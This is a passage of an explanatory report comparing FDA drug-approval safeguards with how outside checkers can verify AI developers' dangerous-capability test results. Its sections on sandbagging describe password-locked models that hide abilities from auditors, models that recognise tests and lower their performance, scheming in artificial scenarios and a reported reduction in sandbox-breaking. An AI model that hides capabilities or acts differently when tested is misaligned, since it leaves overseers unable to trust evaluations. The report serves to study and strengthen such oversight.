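# Which Drug-Approval Safeguards Work for Checking AI Developers' Capability Evidence

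## How drug trials and AI capability tests produce the evidence a checker sees

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and that it works. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, which plans, pays for and runs the trials. Over a century, the FDA has built safeguards to address this conflict of interest. It agrees on the trial plan in advance, demands the data, inspects the trial sites, can refuse approval, and keeps collecting reports of harm once the drug is on sale.

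Like drug companies, the developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, test their own products, but with far fewer outside safeguards. They test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and then publish an account of the results. An official, insurer or outside researcher who wants to check a claim that a model lacks such an ability has to start from that account. The question is how many of the drug regulator's tools this checker could use.

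The company with a stake in the result is called the sponsor in drug regulation and the developer in AI. The sponsor pays for a drug's trials, runs them and submits the results. It need not have discovered the drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a Harvard study of whether drug-style regulation suits AI, explains that the FDA deals with whichever firm prepares and submits the file. The developer trains a model and usually tests it.

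### From compound to pharmacy

A sponsor first tests a compound on animals. Before testing it on people, the sponsor needs Investigational New Drug (IND) status from the FDA, so the agency knows about a trial before the first volunteer takes a dose. Carpenter and Ezell give some weight to this early notice. The FDA has a record of the drug, and hospitals, statisticians and funding agencies all take part, so a sponsor cannot easily run a trial that nobody outside the company knows about.

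Human trials then go through three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy ones, to check for basic toxicity. In phases 2 and 3, they give it to hundreds and then often thousands of patients with the disease, to learn whether it works and what harm it does. Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome researchers measure to decide whether the drug succeeded, such as survival after one year. Sponsors follow a protocol, a written trial plan that the FDA has agreed to, according to *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of the FDA by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI and data research body. During the trials, the FDA sees results on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor, but in less detail. Carpenter and Ezell concede in a footnote that the sponsor alone holds some phase 3 records.

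The sponsor combines all of this with data on how it will manufacture the drug in a new drug application, or dossier. The FDA approves or refuses the drug based on this huge file. Carpenter and Ezell call this arrangement approval regulation, in which a regulator requires testing and can refuse sale based on the results. They argue that these two powers reinforce each other. Sponsors test in the way the FDA wants because they cannot sell the drug without the results, and they test more than they otherwise would because the FDA's bar for launching a drug is likely to be higher than their own.

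After approving a drug, the FDA can order the sponsor to run further trials, called phase 4 or postmarketing trials. It also inspects factories, collects reports of adverse events (harm that may have come from the drug), changes labels and can take a drug off the market. But *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, describes a significant drop after market entry in both the agency's ability to act and its record of acting successfully.

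### From training run to release

A developer trains a frontier model on a very large number of computer chips and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments in training. The developer's staff often start using the new model well before the public does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a review process before such internal use. The company also covers unreleased models in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic document about the dangers of its models in general.

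Dangerous capability tests measure whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which they, or a law, require stronger safeguards. Most thresholds come from the developer's own safety framework, a published policy that sets out which abilities the company worries about and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Developers can change their own frameworks. The August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among Anthropic's policy changes, and Anthropic judged the models it released that autumn against that threshold.

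A drug trial can measure what a tablet does once patients swallow it, but the result of an AI capability test also depends on how well testers draw out the model's abilities. A model may refuse a harmful request, or do a task badly because the tester phrased it poorly or gave the model no tools. Testers therefore use prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to get the model to show its full ability, a process called elicitation. One method is to test a "helpful-only" version, which a developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and the difference between the ability it shows and its full ability is called the elicitation gap.

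Outsiders also test models if the developer invites them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Independent organisations run their own tests on early checkpoints, sometimes with the safeguards off and sometimes with access to the model's written reasoning. Others review OpenAI's methods without repeating the tests. Subject experts try the model on their own work and fill in surveys. For GPT-5 and an earlier agent, biologists and other experts invented complete scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

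When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on the tests, the results and the safeguards. The developer can change the card afterwards. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the log at the front of its GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's scores on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on a new agent product that runs on the model. New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic published three system cards in ten weeks, on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026.

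Money and records sit in different hands along the two paths:

| Stage | New drug | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main tests | The sponsor pays for animal studies and holds the results. The FDA grants IND status. | The developer pays for training and holds every checkpoint. No US federal agency issues a licence. |
| Main tests | The sponsor pays. Clinics keep the patients' original records, and the sponsor holds the combined data. | The developer pays for its own tests and holds the transcripts. It may pay the outsiders it invites. |
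| Written case | The sponsor sends the full application to the FDA. | The developer publishes a system card. |
| Decision | The FDA decides. Fees from industry help to fund its review. | The developer decides. |
| Afterwards | The sponsor pays for further trials. The FDA collects reports of harm. | The developer monitors its own service and holds the usage records. |

### What a reader learns from one system card

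The tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological weapons are an example of this. On 9 November, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to organisations that apply and pass a check.

The *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, defines Anthropic's two thresholds in this domain. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion in the *System Card* (2026) for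 Claude Opus 5.5, partly because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

For Mythos 5.2, the evidence on CB-2 came largely from people working with the model. The commentator thezvi quotes the main results from the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert participants had sixteen hours for a task on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored the teams' reports. Of the sixteen people in each scenario, thirteen on the phage task and fourteen on the rare-earth task said they could not have finished in time without the model. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, while the corresponding estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also describes persistent failures of judgment, such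 as a habit of overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

This account is fairly detailed, but it has some weaknesses. The time savings are estimates and opinions, not a measured difference between teams with and without the model. Neither subject is itself a weapon, so the tasks appear to be stand-ins, and a reader has to trust that skill at them reflects skill at weapons work. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to product features and tool use and not necessarily to the model. A team with better tools might have scored higher on feasibility, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

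The largest omission, in thezvi's view, is the decision rule. He agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that readers do not know what higher number would have changed the verdict, and doubts that this method will catch in advance the model that does cross it. A drug sponsor who reported a trial this way, with scores for several outcomes and no endpoint, would struggle to satisfy the FDA. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, notes that the evidence depends heavily on human-run exercises. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers could find, on designing RNA sequences, came from a card published in May.

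Anthropic does disclose some weaknesses in its own evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The article also lists three outside testers that had the model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR tested an early version, which a passage quoted by thezvi describes as stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

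A checker who reads only the card can also miss a company's later conclusions. In a different domain, AI research, Anthropic's card put the company below the threshold. The day after the release, thezvi reports, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing a firm makes before it sells shares to the public, to say that it had met that threshold, based on the models it expected to build.

Developers vary in how much of their method they include in such a document. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to see which parts of its chemical and biological testing each company reported and which it left out. Drug reviewers need such a comparison less because the FDA tells sponsors what to submit.

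### Why the checker depends on the party under check

Governments sometimes test products themselves. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish from November 2026, gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes the data. Drugs and AI models are harder to test this way.

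Cost is part of the reason companies run drug trials themselves. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the experiments are the expensive part of drug regulation, and the agency's decision costs little by comparison. A public body that ran the trials would have to find that money. Company fees already help fund the agency's review, and AI Now objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the firms that pay those fees. Public funding for testing AI is small. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the same Associated Press report.

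Expertise is also scarce outside the companies. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. OpenAI asked outside assessors only to review the method, over several weeks, because running the experiment takes infrastructure and skills "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". That explanation suits OpenAI's interests, but it is probably true. The FDA has a milder form of the problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the agency sometimes has to rely on industry's knowledge, mostly in new fields without settled benchmarks, and warned that this invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

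Before release, an AI model exists only on machines the developer controls, so outsiders see only as much of it as the developer allows. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Under sample contract terms the company has published, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, and testers need written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. Governments can also hinder outside testing. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the UK institute early access to their models, then dropped the request in October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which relays a Telegraph story. Drug sponsors also know more than their regulator, because they own the compound and run the trial. But they cannot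 sell the drug until the FDA is satisfied, so they have a reason to hand over what it asks for.

### Who has drawn the comparison

People have compared AI regulation with the FDA for years, and some in the industry have supported the idea. AI Now quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities.

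The Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest case for FDA-style oversight of AI. After interviewing 20 experts, it concluded that foundation models, general-purpose models such as GPT-4, are at least as complex and novel as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommended requiring approval, including outside audits, before such models reach the market. However, it mainly compared them with devices rather than drugs, and it acknowledged that the FDA assesses products in narrow contexts while a foundation model has no single use.

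AI Now was less enthusiastic and called "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thought FDA methods translate best to particular applications, where someone can test whether a product works for its purpose. It doubted that anyone could list the underlying model's possible harms in advance. It most admired how the FDA's approval requirement makes companies find out how their own drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell took a similar middle position, warning that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if anyone applied it simplistically, because it assumes conditions that AI may not meet, such as an identifiable product and measurable risks.

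American officials who mentioned the FDA in 2026 mostly rejected it as a model for regulating AI. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July that the administration would not create an "FDA for AI" or require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Instead, the administration set up a voluntary scheme. Developers could give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the government got no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September.

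Drug approval and AI capability testing differ in four main ways. A drug is a fixed compound, whereas a model changes with new checkpoints, tools and safeguards. A drug trial has an agreed endpoint, but a capability test is open-ended because testers can always try another way to elicit a capability. Drug regulators can carry out site inspections, visiting the places where a trial ran to compare the submitted data with the original records. The closest equivalent in AI is access to the developer's own systems, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company. Once a drug is on sale, regulators carry out postmarket surveillance, collecting and analysing evidence of harm. AI developers do misuse monitoring, searching their own services for users or AI agents doing harmful things.

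A drug safeguard applied to AI can have one of three outcomes. It transfers if a checker could use the same procedure unchanged and expect it to do the same job. It transfers with changes if its purpose still applies but the procedure relies on something that drugs have and models lack, so someone has to redesign it. It fails if the missing thing is so central that a redesign would amount to a different safeguard. A safeguard's record with drugs also matters, because some work less well for medicines than their reputation suggests.

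## Make sure a pass means the danger was absent and not missed

A sponsor wins approval for a drug by showing that it has an effect. In the usual efficacy trial, the sponsor has to show that patients taking the drug did better than patients taking a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Mistakes tend to count against the sponsor. If patients forget their pills, or clinics enrol people who do not have the disease, the two groups end up looking alike and the drug fails. That is why, according to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline on trial design, placebo-controlled trials have "built-in incentives for trial excellence".

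A dangerous capability test works the other way round. The model passes if the testers find nothing, so weak elicitation helps the developer. A low score can mean that the model is harmless or that a careless test missed a dangerous capability.

The usual statistical rules do not help. A drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing, and the rules limit the chance of rejecting that assumption by mistake, which would mean approving a useless drug, the error regulators worry about most. A tester who applies the same rules to an AI model starts from the assumption that the model lacks the ability, so the rules limit false alarms but not how many models pass despite having it.

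### What a bluff is worth

Statisticians have worked out when it pays a company to submit a product it knows to be bad. Let p be the chance that the bad product passes, R the reward for passing and C the cost of the test. On average the company gains by bluffing if

p × R > C

Suppose a company has an ineffective drug that would earn $1 billion if approved, and a trial costs $50 million. Under the usual standard, the drug has a 0.025 chance of beating the placebo by luck. The trial would therefore bring in an average of 0.025 × $1 billion, or $25 million, so the company would lose $25 million on average and has no reason to run it. The FDA typically expects two successful trials, which cuts the chance of passing by luck to 0.000625. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) puts the average loss under that standard at $49 million, with the same cost and reward.

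This protection depends on the drug's value and the approval standard. Bates and colleagues calculate that a bluffer with a $100 billion drug would gain $13 million on average even under the two-trial standard. If the FDA approved a drug whenever either of two trials succeeded, p would be 0.0494, and a bluff on a $10 billion drug would gain $444 million on average. That rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

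If a model has a dangerous capability and the test finds it 40% of the time, the chance of passing, p, is 0.6. With the same reward and cost, the developer gains 0.6 × $1 billion − $50 million, or $550 million on average. Testing such a model would be unprofitable only if p were below C/R, which is 0.05 here, so the test would have to detect the capability more than 95% of the time. A cheaper test would have to detect it even more often, because the developer has less to lose. At $5 million, the figure would be more than 99.5%.

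The $1 billion is probably too high for AI. A developer whose model fails can often release it anyway with stronger safeguards, so R is only the extra profit from releasing it without them. Even if that extra profit were $100 million, the bluff would still be worth $10 million.

Few developers are likely to bluff knowingly. Bates and colleagues admit that drug companies seldom know for certain whether a drug works, and that their sums leave out lawsuits, wary insurers and damage to a company's reputation. Developers have some of the same worries, as well as their own reasons for wanting to know what a model can do. The more realistic problem is how hard they look. Let d be the share of capable models that a test detects. From a capable model, the developer's average payoff is

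(1 − d) × R − C

A better test costs the AI developer more money and lowers the chance of passing. A better drug trial also costs more, but if the drug works, it raises the sponsor's chance of approval. The sponsor's payoff in that case is w × R − C, where w is the trial's chance of showing the effect, R is the value of approval, and C is the cost of the trial.

The standard models of drug approval mostly leave out hidden effort, which matters in capability tests because outsiders can rarely see how hard the developer's staff tried. In the model by Bates and colleagues, a company decides whether to run a trial but cannot secretly affect the result. Carpenter and Ting's 2007 model, as Carpenter and Ezell describe it, lets the company start with better information about its product than the regulator has, but assumes that everyone sees every experiment. Later papers, which *Principal-agent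 hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) reviews, add companies that dislike risk and regulators who deal with many different companies.

Bates and colleagues would solve this by tying a company's reward to the strength of its evidence. They use an e-value, a score calculated from the trial data that averages no more than 1 if the product is bad. The regulator would cap the company's income from the product at the cost of the trial multiplied by the score, so a company that knew its product was bad could at best break even on average. For the model above, suppose the test also wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. A harmless model then passes 95% of the time and a capable one 60% of the time. The ratio, about 1.6, is a valid e-value, and a $50 million test would let the developer earn at most $79 million. If the test caught 80% of capable models, the ratio would be 4.75 and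 the cap about $238 million.

The FDA does not cap drug profits, and a cap on AI profits seems even less likely. But the sums still show that a pass is only as reliable as the test's detection rate, so a system card that gives a score without that rate leaves out the number a checker most needs.

### Drug trials that pass by finding nothing

Drug regulators know this problem well because some drug trials, such as non-inferiority trials, also pass by finding nothing. Where a good treatment exists, giving sick patients a placebo may be unethical, so the sponsor compares the new drug with the established one and tries to show that it is not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. This works only if the trial has assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or useless one. Without it, a useless drug can pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas an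 ordinary efficacy trial would fail.

Suppose 80 in 100 patients recover on an established antibiotic and 50 would recover without treatment. A sponsor tests a new antibiotic that does nothing, and it passes if the trial shows that its recovery rate is less than 20 points below the old drug's. In a well-run trial, the new drug is 30 points behind and fails. But if half the patients assigned the old drug skip their pills, only about 65 in 100 of that group recover. The new drug is then 15 points behind, and it passes if the trial is large enough.

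The FDA guideline acknowledges that sponsors have a "much weaker stimulus" to avoid such errors in these trials. It asks sponsors to show beforehand that similar past trials reliably detected the established drug's effect. After the trial, reviewers should check that it ran like those earlier ones, with similar patients and doses and few dropouts. An odd result in the comparison group, such as a cure rate of 65% instead of 80%, is a warning sign. Some conditions lack this historical evidence. Effective drugs for depression, anxiety and angina often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so a finding of "no worse" in those fields shows very little.

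The same principle applies to safety. Under the guideline, a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular harm should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it. If the trial fails to detect the harm from that treatment, finding no harm from the new drug is not evidence that the drug doesn't cause it. The added treatment is called a positive control, and drug regulators rely on it most in the thorough QT study.

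The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG), is the time from when the heart's lower chambers begin to contract until they have reset. Some drugs lengthen it, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm and sometimes sudden death, and several have left the market for this reason. The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) describes how sponsors should test for the effect, usually in healthy volunteers. Lengthening of about 5 milliseconds is enough to concern regulators. A drug passes if the sponsor can say with 95% confidence that its average effect is below 10 milliseconds. Where it is safe, volunteers also take much higher doses than patients would, so that the study covers the worst case.

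Such a small effect is easy to miss, because the interval varies with posture, meals and time of day. So some volunteers take a positive control, a drug known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, sponsors have overwhelmingly chosen moxifloxacin, an antibiotic.

The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) sets the current rules. The study must detect the control's effect, and it must be able to detect an effect as small as 5 milliseconds. If the control's effect is too large, reviewers may doubt that the study could have found a small one. A study is also suspect if it measures a much smaller effect than the control usually has.

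A sponsor can now omit the positive control in some cases, for instance if the drug reached about twice the concentration in volunteers that it is likely to reach in patients at most. Without that margin or reassuring laboratory evidence, the agency is still reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect.

These studies appear to have worked. In a review of their first decade, Applied Clinical Trials found that 46 of 205 applications were for drugs that lengthened the interval. The FDA approved 41 of them with label restrictions. The review also reported that no new drug had caused a death from this rhythm since the rules took effect, but objected that companies had abandoned many compounds on suspicion alone.

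In 2007 a pooled analysis of trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, might cause heart attacks. The FDA responded with *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), which asked sponsors of new diabetes drugs to show that any added cardiovascular risk was below a set limit. They had to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug with the rate in a comparison group, and show with 95% confidence that the ratio was below 1.8. If they could not also show that it was below 1.3, they generally had to run another trial after approval.

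Small trials fail this rule because they record few heart attacks, which makes the range of plausible ratios so wide that its upper end lies above the limit. By a standard approximation, a trial whose two groups are the same size and have the same number of events needs at least about 45 events to meet the 1.8 limit and about 225 to meet the 1.3 limit. To help trials record enough events, the FDA told sponsors to include older and sicker patients and suggested that trials last at least two years instead of the usual three to six months. An independent committee that did not know which drug each patient took had to judge the events.

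*FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) reported that none of the large trials that followed found an increased risk. That month, the FDA (2020) announced a draft guidance to replace the 2008 rules. The trials may have found nothing because the drugs were safe, or because sponsors dropped risky ones early. But a positive control would help close a gap in the diabetes rules. A large trial in which many patients stop taking the drug can still produce a narrow range around a ratio close to 1. An upper limit protects against too little data, but much less against errors that hide a difference.

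### Adding a known danger to an AI test

An AI tester can use a positive control too, by running the same test on a model that has the capability. If the test fails to detect the capability there, a pass for the new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. The control can be a model already shown to have the capability, or one in which researchers have planted or hidden it.

Known capable models are the more natural choice, but developers have few of them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known weapons, so the company could use it to check that a test given to a later model can detect that ability. Anthropic has named no model that meets CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. The QT study avoids this problem because doctors already knew of drugs that lengthen the interval. Carpenter and Ezell similarly observe that drug regulators usually know where to look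 for harm and have long experience measuring it, for instance in the liver.

The FDA's rule about the size of the control's effect applies here too. A good control is a model only just above the threshold, because even a crude test will probably detect what a model far above it can do.

Researchers can also hide a capability the model already has, so they don't have to teach it anything dangerous. In a method called password-locking, they train the model to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. They can use the password to measure what the model can really do, then check whether a test finds the ability without it. Researchers used this method in 2024 and 2025 to study whether testers could recover the hidden ability, but fewer studied whether testers could tell locked models from unlocked ones without raising false alarms.

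In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to work out which ones were hiding abilities. Each password-locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task. The red team also prepared harmless decoys, which could score no more than five points below the original model. Some decoys had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

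The blue team did fairly well in a practice round with simple models, although it missed one of the two locked models. In the first phase of the harder final round, it had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two locked ones, so the only model it cleared was hiding an ability.

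In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few worked examples. The team found the locked model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training was much better at bringing out abilities than at showing which models had hidden them. Training on a single correct example of the task restored every locked model to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had hidden abilities. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work.

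These results come from one blue team and ten models, which Taylor and colleagues say is too few to estimate a detection rate. They used only tests with clear right answers, and built both of the final round's locked models from the same base model. Even so, a checker should be wary of a pass that rests on prompts and transcripts alone. This is especially true for open-ended tasks such as planning a new weapon, where Taylor and colleagues expect hidden ability to be harder to detect.

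### Whether a planted weakness is a fair stand-in

A password-locked model is an artificial test case. Researchers taught it a simple rule, and one worked example may be enough to undo it. A model that developed its own reasons to underperform might be harder to correct. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading too much into their success with training.

Planted weaknesses can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it in writing, and the blue team could not catch them by reading their reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think this setup is probably too pessimistic for today's models and most closely matches the case of a developer that deliberately tries to fool its assessors.

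A control can be useful without being a perfect copy of the danger. If a test misses a planted weakness, testers should fix the test before relying on a pass. If it finds the weakness, that shows only that it can find weaknesses of that kind. Moxifloxacin has a similar limitation because it is only one of the drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The FDA recommends considering a control from the new drug's own class if that class is known to lengthen the interval.

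The comparison with moxifloxacin is imperfect. A QT study measures the heartbeat itself, so it can detect a longer interval whatever chemistry caused it. A capability test may find an ability hidden in one way and miss the same ability hidden in another. The positive control can still transfer to AI, but testers need several kinds of control, including naturally capable models where they exist and harmless models to measure false alarms.

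### How much a pass should lower suspicion

Suppose testers try 100 times to get a model to do something dangerous and fail every time. If the true success rate is s, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − s)^100. That chance falls to 5% when s is about 3%, so testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 3%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of attempts.

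If the success rate were 3%, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts with no successes. These limits also assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful if testers repeat the same prompt or plan.

Most importantly, the 3% limit applies only to the prompts, tools and effort the testers used. If they made 100 attempts on a password-locked model without the password, they might well see no successes, and the 3% limit would be correct for anyone else who lacked the password. But it would not cover what the model could do after one worked example. More attempts of the same kind would only make the limit more precise for the conditions tested, just as a huge diabetes trial would be a poor test of the drug if few patients took it. A limit like the one in the diabetes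 guidance could therefore be used for AI if developers also had to state the level of elicitation behind it and support that level with a positive control.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a pass should change a checker's estimate that a model has the capability. Suppose the checker's estimate before the test is 20%, and the test wrongly flags 5% of models that lack the capability. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 200 have the capability.

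| Share of capable models the test detects | Capable models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| 40% | 120 | 760 | 14% |
| 5% | 190 | 760 | 20% |

If a test has an 80% detection rate, a pass cuts the estimated risk from 20% to 5%. With a 40% detection rate, a pass only cuts it to about 14%. If the test flags capable models no more often than harmless ones, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%.

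Running a weak test again helps only if the second run could catch what the first one missed. Two fully independent passes on the 40% test would bring the risk down to about 9%. But if the test misses a model because no one thought to give the model the right tool, a second run without that tool will miss it too.

Positive controls are the obvious way to estimate the detection rate, but a tester needs many of them. To say with 95% confidence that a test finds at least 80% of planted capabilities, a tester would need to plant 14 and find them all. Taylor and colleagues had only two locked models in each round. Until developers run more controls, a checker should repeat the calculation with several plausible detection rates and see whether the decision changes.

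### When the test subject recognises the test

Unlike a drug, patients and doctors can tell that a test is under way, and their expectations affect results. Many trials are therefore double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what. The FDA guideline explains that patients who know they have the real drug may report feeling better, and doctors who know may look harder for an improvement. Blinding sometimes fails, for instance when patients recognise a side effect. One remedy is to have someone who does not know which treatment each patient received judge the results.

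Blinded judging can be applied to AI without changes. People who grade answers should not know whether an answer came from the new model, an older one or a human expert. The FDA treats blinded judging as essential in the QT study. A sponsor does not have to hide which volunteers took the positive control, as long as the people reading the heart traces do not know who did.

Blinding the test subject is much harder. Patients in a drug trial know they are in a trial but not which treatment they have, and being in a trial affects both groups about equally. A model would have to be unable to tell that it was being tested. If it identifies a possible test and deliberately does worse, the testers underestimate its ability, and they have no comparison group to reveal the error.

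A positive control may not reveal it either. Suppose a developer checks its test on an older model that is less likely to notice it is being tested. The test finds the capability in the older model, so it looks sound, but the newer model recognises the test and hides the same capability. The FDA's rules for the QT study do not need to cover this, because a drug does not behave differently when someone is measuring it.

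Some evidence supports parts of this worry. Taylor and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models recognised tests, behaved differently during them and lowered their performance to match that of a weaker system. In some artificial scenarios, models also schemed to reach a goal. Anthropic reported more frequent suspicion in its Claude 5.2 models, but it counted only suspicion that the models put in writing, so it could have missed some. Noticing a test is different from cheating on it, though, and Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch today's models if they underperformed on purpose.

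A model can also underperform without any plan to deceive. A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability with training that only hides it. The developer may also train a model to stop refusing and get one that no longer refuses openly but still does the task worse than it could.

Blinding the subject, as drug trials do, therefore fails for AI. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, but they have no equivalent of an identical dummy pill and cannot reliably confirm that the model was fooled. Training the model on worked examples is a better safeguard because it does not depend on fooling the model. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this now, with examples of the task being tested.

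The blue team got its examples from a stronger model. A developer at the frontier may not have one, so human experts might have to write the examples. Training also requires more access than outside testers may get. Without that access, they are in the same position as the blue team in its first phase, when the only model it cleared was hiding an ability. A checker who cannot train the model should at least ask whether the developer did, on which tasks, and how much the scores rose.

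## Establish which version was tested and when a change needs a new test

Testers measure a detection rate on one version of a model. Developers keep changing their models before and after release, so a checker has to find out which version produced a result and whether the result still holds for the version people now use. Drug regulators also have to decide whether earlier results still hold when a company alters a tablet or changes its factory equipment.

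### How drug regulation keeps a product the same

An FDA approval covers one active ingredient in a stated strength and form, such as a 50 mg tablet, along with the recipe for its inactive ingredients, the manufacturing process and the limits on impurities. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* requires the company to tell the agency about any change beyond the variation that the approval already allows. (The eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations, and an NDA is a new drug application.)

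What the company must do depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's quality in a way that matters for safety or effectiveness. If the potential is substantial, as with a new recipe or a new synthesis that may alter the impurities, the company needs the FDA's approval before it sells the changed product. If the potential is moderate, the company notifies the FDA and waits 30 days, during which the agency can decide to require approval. If the potential is minimal, as with less colouring or a code embossed on the tablet, the company describes the change in its next annual report. The company can make some changes, including strengthening the warnings on the label, as soon as the FDA receives the notice.

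The company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change, even a minor one, before selling the drug made with it. It can also ask the FDA to approve a protocol that sets out the tests for a type of change and the results required. A later change of that type may then need only a lighter form of notice.

These rules do not catch every problem. In 2012 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai changed how it made valsartan, a blood pressure drug. The new process produced NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, but regulators did not learn of it until 2018, when recalls followed in many countries. Routine purity tests did not look for NDMA because nobody expected it.

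### Proving that two tablets are the same

If a change to a drug is large enough, the company must show that the new version behaves like the old one in the body. Makers of generic drugs must show the same thing when they copy a brand-name drug. The usual method is a bioequivalence study, in which a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions, with enough time between them for the first dose to clear. Researchers measure the drug in the volunteers' blood and compare the two versions' total exposure over time and peak concentration.

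For each quantity, the researchers divide the new version's average by the old version's. The two versions count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval around each ratio lies entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25.

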